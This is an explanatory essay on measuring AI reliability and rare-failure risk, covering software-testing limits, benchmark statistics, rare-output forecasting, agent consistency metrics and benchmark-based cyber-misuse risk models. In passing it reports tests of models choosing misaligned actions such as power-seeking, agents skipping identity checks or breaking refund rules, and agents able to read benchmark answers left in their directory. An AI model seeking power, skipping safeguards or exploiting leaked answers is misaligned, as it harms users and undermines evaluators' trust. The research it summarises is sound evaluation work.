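In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could establish the reliability that safety-critical software needs. They considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. A system that just met that requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Seeing one failure would take, on average, over a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

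Programmers fix each fault they find, and a "reliability growth model" extrapolates the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from six experimental programs. One program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six successive versions. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last fault would take about 340,000 years to appear.

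Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns from testing a military-style command and control system. Reaching an average time to failure of 289 units took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching 1,054 units took 70 times that long. Returns diminish because the common faults show up early and leave the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

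They also put the problem in Bayesian terms, as a calculation of how much an observer should believe after seeing the evidence. Suppose the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then watches the system run for t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only about a 0.1% chance of running a million. Any greater confidence has to come from something other than the test.

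The time needed depends on how quickly each test runs. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days would be enough for a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test. They thought this would be little help for flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. Language models can be tested faster because a developer can run many copies at once. Generating 300,000 short answers is affordable, but a person or a program also has to grade them.

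### Evidence from outside the test

Engineers rarely start from ignorance, but success with earlier systems is a weak basis for claims about failure rates measured in billionths. If a company has built n similar systems by the same method and all met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that the next one will too as (n + 1) / (n + 2), for an observer with no earlier opinion. After ten successes, this is 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance of missing the target. The calculation also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, which is often doubtful with AI models because developers may change the data, the training method and the size of the model all at once.

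Design offers more assurance against rare failures than testing does. Engineers can keep a system simple, change it in small steps, separate the safety functions from everything else, and prove mathematically that parts of it meet their specifications. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are practical only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. A proof also applies only to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

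By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought good design practice was best seen as evidence that a program has no faults at all. They called the chance of this the program's "probability of perfection". Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby applied this idea to systems with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. Suppose the complex channel fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and the simple one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any fault. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most 1 in 10 million. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* points out that any engineer can do this calculation. A large neural network could only be the complex channel, so using the argument for one depends on finding a safeguard simple enough to trust.

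How much redundancy improves software reliability depends on whether the versions fail independently. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, this chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

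John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program, written by different programmers, on a million inputs each. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Language models may also fail on the same inputs, so a model used to check another may miss its errors.

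Showing that the versions fail independently would take as long as the test that redundancy was meant to avoid. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions fail independently and estimate the system's failure rate at 3 in 10 billion hours, over 300 times too low.

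The remaining option is to release the system and watch it. A service with a million uses a day accumulates 300,000 uses in about seven hours. Some complex software has demonstrated very high reliability this way. US telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the public is exposed to failures while the evidence accumulates, and a failure that nobody reports looks the same as a success. A March 2026 NIST report covers the difficulties of monitoring deployed AI systems. A repair can also introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it could be than the old one. After each update, evaluators have to restart the count of uses without a failure or argue that the change was harmless.

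None of these replies closes a gap of several orders of magnitude, and regulators have had to decide what to do about it. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the rules for aircraft software required a very low failure probability but, since nobody could prove it, accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification". The rules called for good practice and documentation. Draft guidelines from Britain's nuclear inspectors did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety systems.

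Readers often took this figure, or 1 in 100,000, as the general limit of what anyone can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini said in their 2011 article that they had never proposed a general limit. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, and cheaper computing had already moved it by making very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt in such tests is whether the simulation is realistic and the automatic grader is right.

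### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Most AI benchmarks have far too few questions to detect one-in-a-million failures. Even for ordinary error rates, the confidence interval depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), distinguishes two quantities that evaluators usually report as one.

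*Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the particular questions in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is its performance on the whole population of similar questions from which those could have come. The best estimate of both may be the same number, but they have different uncertainties. Language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so let pᵢ be the probability that a model gets question i right. With n questions and m runs of each, the squared standard errors are:

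- benchmark accuracy: average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (n × m)
- generalized accuracy: average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (n × m) + variance of pᵢ / n

More runs shrink the first term towards zero, but only more questions can shrink the second.

If a model always answers the same 140 of 200 questions correctly and the other 60 incorrectly, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%. Its generalized accuracy is 70% give or take 6 points, because it might have done better or worse on another 200 questions.

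If a second model always gets 134 right, including 14 that the first gets wrong, the first model is certainly better on this benchmark, by 3 points. On similar questions in general, the difference is 3 points give or take nearly 6, so the second model could be better. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the publication, notes that some pairs of real models may likewise differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A hospital choosing a model needs to know the generalized accuracy, since its doctors will ask questions that aren't in the benchmark.

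The researchers tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). They compared simple averages with a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's capability and each question's difficulty, and treats the questions as a sample from a larger set. On GPQA-Diamond, the usual formula gave intervals that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy, and valid but imprecise for generalized accuracy (accuracy across the larger set). Running each question several times narrowed the intervals, and the mixed model narrowed them further while giving similar estimates.

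The extra precision comes from extra assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check. The mixed model also separates variation between questions from variation between runs on the same question, which an average does not show. A set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the tables, the models tended to answer each question consistently across runs, and scores varied more from question to question. On the arguments, the models were more likely to answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

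### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A test in which a language model never fails can contain more information than the rule of three uses. A model that refuses a dangerous request may have had a 1 in 50 chance of complying, or a 1 in 50 million chance, but the test records a pass either way. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured these chances directly and used them to predict what would happen with many more requests.

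A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate it by sending the query many times and counting how often the behaviour appears. When the unwanted output is a specific piece of text, they can instead use the probability that the model assigns to that text, which takes much less computation. Most queries have tiny elicitation probabilities, and much of the risk often comes from the few with the largest.

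To make the forecast, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They then fit a straight line to those ten points and extrapolate. They use a straight line because extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums, predicts one if the scores belong to a broad class of distributions whose extremes follow a Gumbel pattern.

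On this line, the logarithm of p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³), and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1 in 100 (10⁻²). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast assumes that it will go on doing so:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
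|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3 | 1 in 1,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | −2 | 1 in 100 (measured) |
| 10,000 | −1.33 | 1 in 22 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −0.89 | 1 in 8 (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. In one set of experiments, they generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. In another, they wrote system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and used multiple-choice questions to check whether a model given those prompts chose misaligned actions, such as seeking power. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from samples of up to 90,000, or 500,000 for the overall chance of a harmful output. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries instead of the top ten.

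| What they forecast | Typical error, top-ten method | Typical error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions: probability for the worst query | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Harmful instructions: share of queries above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Harmful instructions: chance of at least one such output (from 1,000 queries) | 20 | 300 |
| Misaligned actions: probability for the worst system prompt | 1.1 | 1.3 |
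| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts that cause one | 11 | 13,000 |

The factors are converted from average errors that the researchers report on a logarithmic scale. A minority of very bad forecasts raises the average to a factor of 50. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers predicted 90,000 queries from 900. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safe when it isn't.

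With errors this large, the estimates cannot be used to calculate expected harm precisely, but they can help a developer decide whether a failure that never appeared in testing is likely to appear after release, which a plain pass rate cannot do.

The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. People who attack a model adapt to it, so this assumption is weakest for misuse. The method also assumes that the ten worst queries already lie on the straight part of the curve, and a different sample can give a different ten. Most of the misuse tests counted only one specific harmful text, although a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer with a key term, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

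The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the sample, but popular models handle billions of queries a day. Extending a forecast to that many queries is the kind of extrapolation Butler and Finelli warned about, since nobody can check it before release. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep measuring elicitation probabilities after release and update the forecast.

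Later work has mostly focused on measuring small probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found queries that produced a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. Its method, importance sampling, uses an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and corrects the estimate for the alteration. If the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in 10, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to produce each of those answers, the original's rate is 1 in 100,000. A few hundred samples from the altered model are enough to estimate it.

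This works only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can become very unstable or collapse if the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that the original produces. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample from the original model and repeatedly shift sampling toward the partial answers that look most likely to end in failure.

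These estimates are hard to check because the true rate is usually unknown. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score them that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The paper also finds that one existing method tends to overestimate rare events.

Even a precise estimate applies only to a particular stream of requests. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts as well as with the model. Littlewood and Strigini had similarly observed that the reliability of operating systems differs greatly between sites.

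## AI agents: repeatability, robustness and knowing when they are wrong

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching a database, editing a file or issuing a refund. Testers usually report its success rate, the share of test tasks it completes. This is a form of accuracy in which each answer may consist of a hundred actions.

Small error rates compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any wrong step ruins the task, it completes about 61% of 50-step tasks (0.99⁵⁰) and 37% of 100-step tasks. An agent that noticed and repaired its mistakes would do better, but *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents rarely recover after a first error, and that in long runs their accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. The success rate on short tasks is therefore a poor predictor of success on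 long ones.

The success rate also measures only how a task ended. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking number. The test records a success, though a stranger who had guessed the number could have changed the booking too. The success rate counts all failures equally, whether the agent misplaced a file or deleted a database.

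### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose two agents each complete 70% of their tasks. The steady agent always completes the same 70 tasks out of 100 and fails the other 30. The erratic agent has a 70% chance of completing any task each time it tries.

The outcome consistency score separates them. An agent's score on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it completes the task. This is 1 when every run ends the same way and 0 when half succeed and half fail. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

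| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |
| Average chance of five successes in five runs | 70% | 17% |
| Average chance of at least one success in five runs | 70% | 99.8% |

Researchers call the chance that all k runs succeed pass^k, and the chance that at least one does pass@k. Neither can be calculated from the average success rate alone. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when the chance of success varies, pass^k is at least the average success rate to the power k. Over five runs with an average success rate of 70%, pass^k is 0.7⁵, or 17%, for the erratic agent and 70% for the steady agent.

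The steady agent is usually easier to make safe because one round of tests identifies the 30 tasks it fails, and the deployer can give those to a person. If the deployer does the same with the 30 or so tasks the erratic agent happened to fail in that round, the agent still fails 30% of the time on the rest. Researchers at Princeton University, where Rabanser and colleagues work, made the same point in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

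The steady agent's advantage depends on recognising the 30 tasks it always fails when they come up in real use, however users phrase them. The erratic agent can be more useful when someone can easily check each result before it takes effect. A programmer who can test each attempt would get a working solution from the erratic agent within five tries on almost every task, but would never get one from the steady agent on those 30. Retrying doesn't help when the first attempt has already done harm, such as sending a refund to the wrong customer.

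### Repeated runs with recent models

A similar trade-off appears between two leading models from 2026. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 programming tasks, each written by an engineer who knew the software. Every model attempted every task five times.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with full credit | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Tasks with full credit at least once | 47 | 36 |
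| Tasks with full credit all five times | 9 | 15 |

Claude Opus 5.5 produced more complete solutions, but GPT-6 Astra repeated its successes more often. Vrdoljak and colleagues recommend Claude Opus 5.5 to users who can sample several attempts and check them, and GPT-6 Astra to users who need a single attempt to be right. They chose tasks that are hard for current models, so everyday success rates should be higher. They also excluded and reran any attempt that hit the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5, although a user would probably count those as failures.

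Much easier tasks show the same problem on a smaller scale. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. These are single questions, not agent tasks. The 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants.

The best five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, the average fell to 85.8%. That average would have been about 61% if each of the 16 answers had an independent 97% chance of being right. The failures must therefore cluster on certain prompts, so these models are closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the models, so a deployer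 would know to check it first.

Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, so the failure rates don't describe ordinary use. People also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly with pen and paper.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure what the success rate leaves out. They reviewed how aviation, nuclear power, car making and other industries assess reliability, and settled on four dimensions:

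- consistency: whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task
- robustness: whether it copes with faults and changed conditions
- predictability: whether its confidence shows when it is likely to fail
- safety: how often it breaks rules, and how serious the violations are

They divided these into twelve measures, each running from 0 to 1, with 1 the best.

| Dimension | Measure | How to calculate it |
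|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² |
| | Types of action | 1 − average difference between two runs in their mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps that must change to turn one run into another |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and so on |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Success rate with faults ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 |
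| | Changed environment | The same ratio, with altered data formats and field names |
| | Reworded instructions | The same ratio, with paraphrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where outcome is 1 or 0 |
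| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | 1 − average severity weight of the tasks with a violation |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It uses only the Brier measure for predictability, because that measure reflects both calibration and discrimination.

The final version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers tested them on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and the researchers used the 165 questions in its validation set. In τ-bench, the agent handles airline customers' requests and can change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

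The protocol was to run each task five times under identical conditions. Where possible, the researchers set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their output, to zero. Agents at ordinary settings may therefore be less consistent than the scores suggest. The researchers also ran the tasks with five paraphrases of the instructions, with simulated tool failures, and with altered data formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100.

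### Reliability rose less than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. Accuracy averaged over the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

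The four dimensions developed differently:

- Consistency improved little. Agents that could complete a task often failed to do so again. They tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

- Robustness to tool faults and changed data formats was close to perfect for most models. Rewording caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can send an agent on a different search. In Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the agent with the highest overall reliability has a rewording score of 0.77, so its success rate of 68.5% would drop to about 53% with paraphrased instructions.

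- Calibration improved clearly in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

- Safety improved, with far fewer rule violations by recent models. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind on τ-bench.

The near-perfect scores for tool faults may overstate the agents' robustness. The testing software introduced a fault into 20% of tool calls, but in the paper's pseudocode, the software itself then retries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so an error would reach the agent in about 2% of calls.

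How far reliability lags also depends on how one compares the two scales. Two OpenAI models illustrate this, with figures from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

| | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
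| Reworded instructions | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Brier | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Safety | 0.968 | 0.962 |

Reliability improved nearly as much as the success rate, relative to how far each started from a perfect score. The failure rate fell by 48%, and the gap between reliability and a perfect score fell by 42%. The success rate rose by 19 percentage points and reliability by 0.08, but reliability had less room to rise.

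The lag in reliability is harder to dismiss on GAIA. According to Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model completed 62.8% of GAIA tasks and had a reliability of 0.79. Another agent completed only 25.7% but had a slightly higher reliability of 0.82.

That comparison also exposes a weakness in outcome consistency, which is perfect for an agent that fails every task. The score can never be lower than (2 × success rate − 1)², so an agent with a success rate of 12.9% scores at least 0.55 however erratic it is. The least accurate agent on GAIA had that success rate and scored 0.84, the same as an agent that completed 79.2% of tasks. The researchers intended their measures to be independent of accuracy, but this one partly depends on it.

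### Confidence and deferral

An agent that can identify the tasks it is likely to get wrong can do less harm without becoming more accurate, because it can pass those tasks to a person. Its stated confidence should be calibrated, so that tasks given 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time. That confidence should also discriminate between successes and failures, which means it tends to be higher for successes.

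Suppose three systems each handle 1,000 tasks and get 800 right. The first assigns 95% confidence to every task, and the second assigns 80%. The third assigns 95% to 800 tasks, of which it gets 760 right, and 20% to the other 200, of which it gets 40 right.

Suppose a wrong action does 10 units of harm. Deferring to a person takes up time worth 1 unit, and the person always gets the task right. The deployer should therefore let a system act only if the expected harm of acting, (1 − confidence) × 10, is less than 1, which means the system's confidence must be above 90%.

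| | Always 95% | Always 80% | 95% or 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| Discrimination (ties count half) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Brier measure | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Tasks deferred | 0 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Wrong actions | 200 | 0 | 40 |
| Total harm | 2,000 | 1,000 | 600 |

Better calibration halves the harm, but only by showing that the system should never act alone, which the deployer could have worked out from the 80% success rate. Discrimination makes the system useful by letting it handle 800 tasks alone with relatively few errors.

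Real agents have made more progress on calibration than on telling their correct answers from their wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that, for most models on τ-bench, deferring the cases the model was least confident about did no better than deferring cases at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than random. Most models did somewhat better on GAIA.

A model's confidence ratings can add little information beyond its overall success rate. A system with success rate a that always states a confidence of a gets a Brier measure of 1 − a(1 − a). For GPT-5.5's success rate on τ-bench, that is 0.837, and the model actually scored 0.844. GPT-5.2 scored 0.695, but would have scored 0.76 by always stating 60%. Much of the improvement in predictability between the two models therefore came from removing overconfidence and from the higher success rate.

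The study also collected confidence ratings only after the agent had finished. That works when the agent is answering a question, since the user can still discard the answer. But an agent that issues refunds would have to rate its confidence before paying, and its ratings might be worse then because it would not yet have seen the result.

### Why safety stays out of the overall score

Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as

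safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations

Each violation has a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 depending on its severity, and only the worst violation in a task counts. The researchers report the safety score separately because an average can hide rare, serious harm. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would have a safety score of 0.99, and including that in the overall score would raise it for most agents.

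GPT-5.5, a milder case, broke a rule in 6.4% of its τ-bench runs, but the violations had an average weight of 0.6, so its safety score was 0.96. Including safety as a fourth equal part would have raised the model's overall reliability from 0.89 to 0.90. The researchers advise treating any decline in safety as a separate constraint instead.

Reporting safety separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because the safety score is also an average. Violations of the lowest severity in 4% of tasks give the same safety score, 0.99, as violations of the highest severity in 1% of tasks. The paper cites Kaplan and Garrick for multiplying probability by severity, although Kaplan and Garrick objected to reducing risk to that product.

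### Limits of the study

The tests are small, especially for safety. Although the protocol specifies five runs per task, the τ-bench figures appear to come from three. GPT-5.5's success rate of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs (26 tasks run three times each). Five runs per task would give 130 runs, and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to 79.5%. The other published figures fit the same pattern.

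If that is right, results were mixed on 5 of the 26 tasks for GPT-5.5, 6 for GPT-5.2, and 7 for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model listed in Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Differences of one or two tasks are too small to show whether consistency has improved. With so few tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate is also uncertain by about 13 points either way.

Using few runs also makes inconsistent agents look better, because a few runs often end the same way by luck. The erratic agent's true outcome consistency is 0.16, but its average score would be 0.33 from five runs and 0.44 from three. The formula in an earlier version of the study had the opposite error, giving zero to every task with mixed results, until four readers pointed out the mistake.

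GPT-5.5's safety score would depend on only five runs with violations. By the rule of three, an agent with no severe violations in such a test could still commit them in up to about 4% of runs, or about 11% if repeated runs of a task add no new information.

The researchers used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to find the violations and grade their severity. They acknowledge that an AI judge has reliability problems and plan to compare its verdicts with human ones. The judge's instructions class exposing personal data as "high" severity, or 6 to 8 out of 10. But when the scores are converted to weights, those above 5.5 and up to 8 count as medium, so such a leak counts half as much as destroying data and only twice as much as a minor error. Other weights, like those compared earlier for medical advice, could change which agent looks safer.

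The two benchmarks also cover little of what agents do, and the researchers tested only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) on each. Both benchmarks needed corrections. In GAIA, agents could find the answers in a file left in their working directory or on websites that host the benchmark, so the researchers removed access to both for the final version. In τ-bench, wrong answer keys had made agents look overconfident when they were confident and right.

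In late November 2026, the tracker still listed the same 15 agents, none from the newest generation of models. Vrdoljak et al. and Kelly et al. found that inconsistent outcomes persist in newer models, but neither study measures how often agents break rules or how well they judge their own confidence.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss in *New Paper* how their conclusion could be wrong. Their choice of measures was partly subjective, though they fixed the list before running the experiments. Reliability could also catch up quickly. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years. They doubt this will happen, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

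Accuracy could also become so high that the pattern of failures no longer matters. For agents that act alone where mistakes have serious consequences, they think this would take a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999%. An agent handling 1,000 tasks a day would then fail between once a day and once every 100 days. None of these benchmarks has nearly enough tasks to confirm a 99.999% success rate.

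## From benchmark scores to estimated harm in general-purpose models

A general-purpose model such as a chatbot has no single task where one can count the errors and estimate the harm from each. Its developers instead publish scores on many benchmarks, some of which test skills that could be used to hurt people. On a test of hacking or biology, a higher score can mean more risk, because a criminal who uses the model gets better help.

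### When a higher score means more potential for harm

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) compares GPT-5 with GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. GPT-5 knows more and writes better, but one could judge it less safe because, unlike GPT-2, it could help someone design a weapon. It would draw on the same knowledge of chemistry that makes it a good tutor.

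Scores for safeguards, such as refusal rates, can also be misleading. Suppose an old model refuses 50% of dangerous requests, and only 1% of the answers it gives would help a criminal. A new model refuses 90%, but 80% of its answers would help. The new model refuses more often, but it gives useful help with 8% of dangerous requests, compared with 0.5% for the old one.

Misuse risk depends on uplift, the increase in what a person can do when helped by an AI system. Uplift varies with the person as well as the model. If a model raises a novice's chance of breaking into a network from 1% to 10%, and an expert's from 60% to 63%, the novice gains three times as many percentage points, even though the model's benchmark score is the same in both cases.

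An uplift study measures this directly by comparing people who are given the model with people who aren't. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to such studies, is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. But uplift studies are expensive, their results apply only to the models tested, and nobody can run a realistic one on a state's espionage agency. Some researchers have therefore tried to estimate uplift from benchmark scores.

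### Six steps from a score to a yearly loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to do this with a risk model, an explicit chain of steps from a cause to a harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine, ransomware against smaller companies, which went through the six steps as follows:

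1. Choose a scenario. A group of about ten criminals with about $1 million breaks into a company of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application. The group copies and encrypts the company's data, and demands a ransom.
2. Split the scenario into factors. These are the number of groups, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The researchers split the chance of success further, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use.
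3. Estimate each factor without AI, from crime statistics, past cases and an expert's review.
4. Choose indicators of what a model can do. The researchers used two benchmarks, Cybench (hacking puzzles from competitions) and BountyBench (real software flaws that earned their finders a reward).
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Run a Monte Carlo simulation on the experts' ranges, as in the hiring example, to get a distribution of expected yearly losses.

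The table shows how the factors combine. The percentages without AI come from the paper, and the experts discussed a starting pool of 200 groups. The number of attempts and all the figures with AI are invented. Each successful attack is assumed to cost the victim $300,000 in recovery, plus $100,000 if the victim pays.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 250 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
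| Getting into the network | 60% | 75% |
| Running malicious code there | 50% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 75% |
| Reaching other machines | 65% | 70% |
| Encrypting the data | 80% | 85% |
| Successful attacks per year | 437 | 1,506 |
| Victims who pay | 30% | 30% |
| Expected yearly loss | $144 million | $497 million |

No step becomes more than a quarter likelier to succeed, but the chance that all five succeed rises from 10.9% to 20.1%. The number of attempts nearly doubles as well, so the loss grows 3.4 times. (The calculation leaves out steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time, which the researchers did not ask the experts about.)

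### From a score to a task

Experts would struggle to say what a Cybench score of 48% means for a ransomware gang. The researchers therefore ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked them about the hardest task a model could solve. For Cybench, they ranked tasks by how long the fastest human team had taken.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, solved 55% of 37 Cybench tasks, or about 20. Murray and colleagues counted five untested tasks as failures and assumed that the model could solve the 20 easiest of 42. But the human experts considered only five tasks, ranked 3rd, 11th, 24th, 34th and 38th from easiest to hardest, so the researchers rounded down from 20 to 11. Under this rule, all models that can solve between 11 and 23 tasks get the same estimates.

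The conversion for BountyBench is rougher. The researchers ranked its 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. The best system they knew of had found the flaws in five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. These ranks add up to 113. Since the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, the researchers credited the system with the 14 easiest tasks, though it had solved only two of those.

They then chose the hardest task within that limit that the human experts had considered, a file-deletion flaw in a program called LibreChat. It is ranked 13th in the paper's text but 16th in its full list. If the list is right, the rule should have selected the task ranked 3rd, and the human estimates for the best AI of the time are based on too high a skill level. The researchers call the procedure imperfect. They expected it to understate what the best models could do, because the benchmark's public results were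 out of date.

### Estimates from nine experts

Each question was about how likely a criminal group with full access to a model would be to develop a certain kind of malware, if a certain task was the hardest the model could solve. A task counted as the hardest if the model succeeded more than nine times in ten on it and on every easier task, and mostly failed at harder ones. Real models don't fit this pattern so neatly. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about half of Cybench's medium tasks and 14% of the hard ones.

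The group had first tried the approach on a single step of an attack. Murray and four colleagues described this work in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). They called the result a preliminary demonstration, but thought it could give indicative probabilities for future models based on their Cybench scores.

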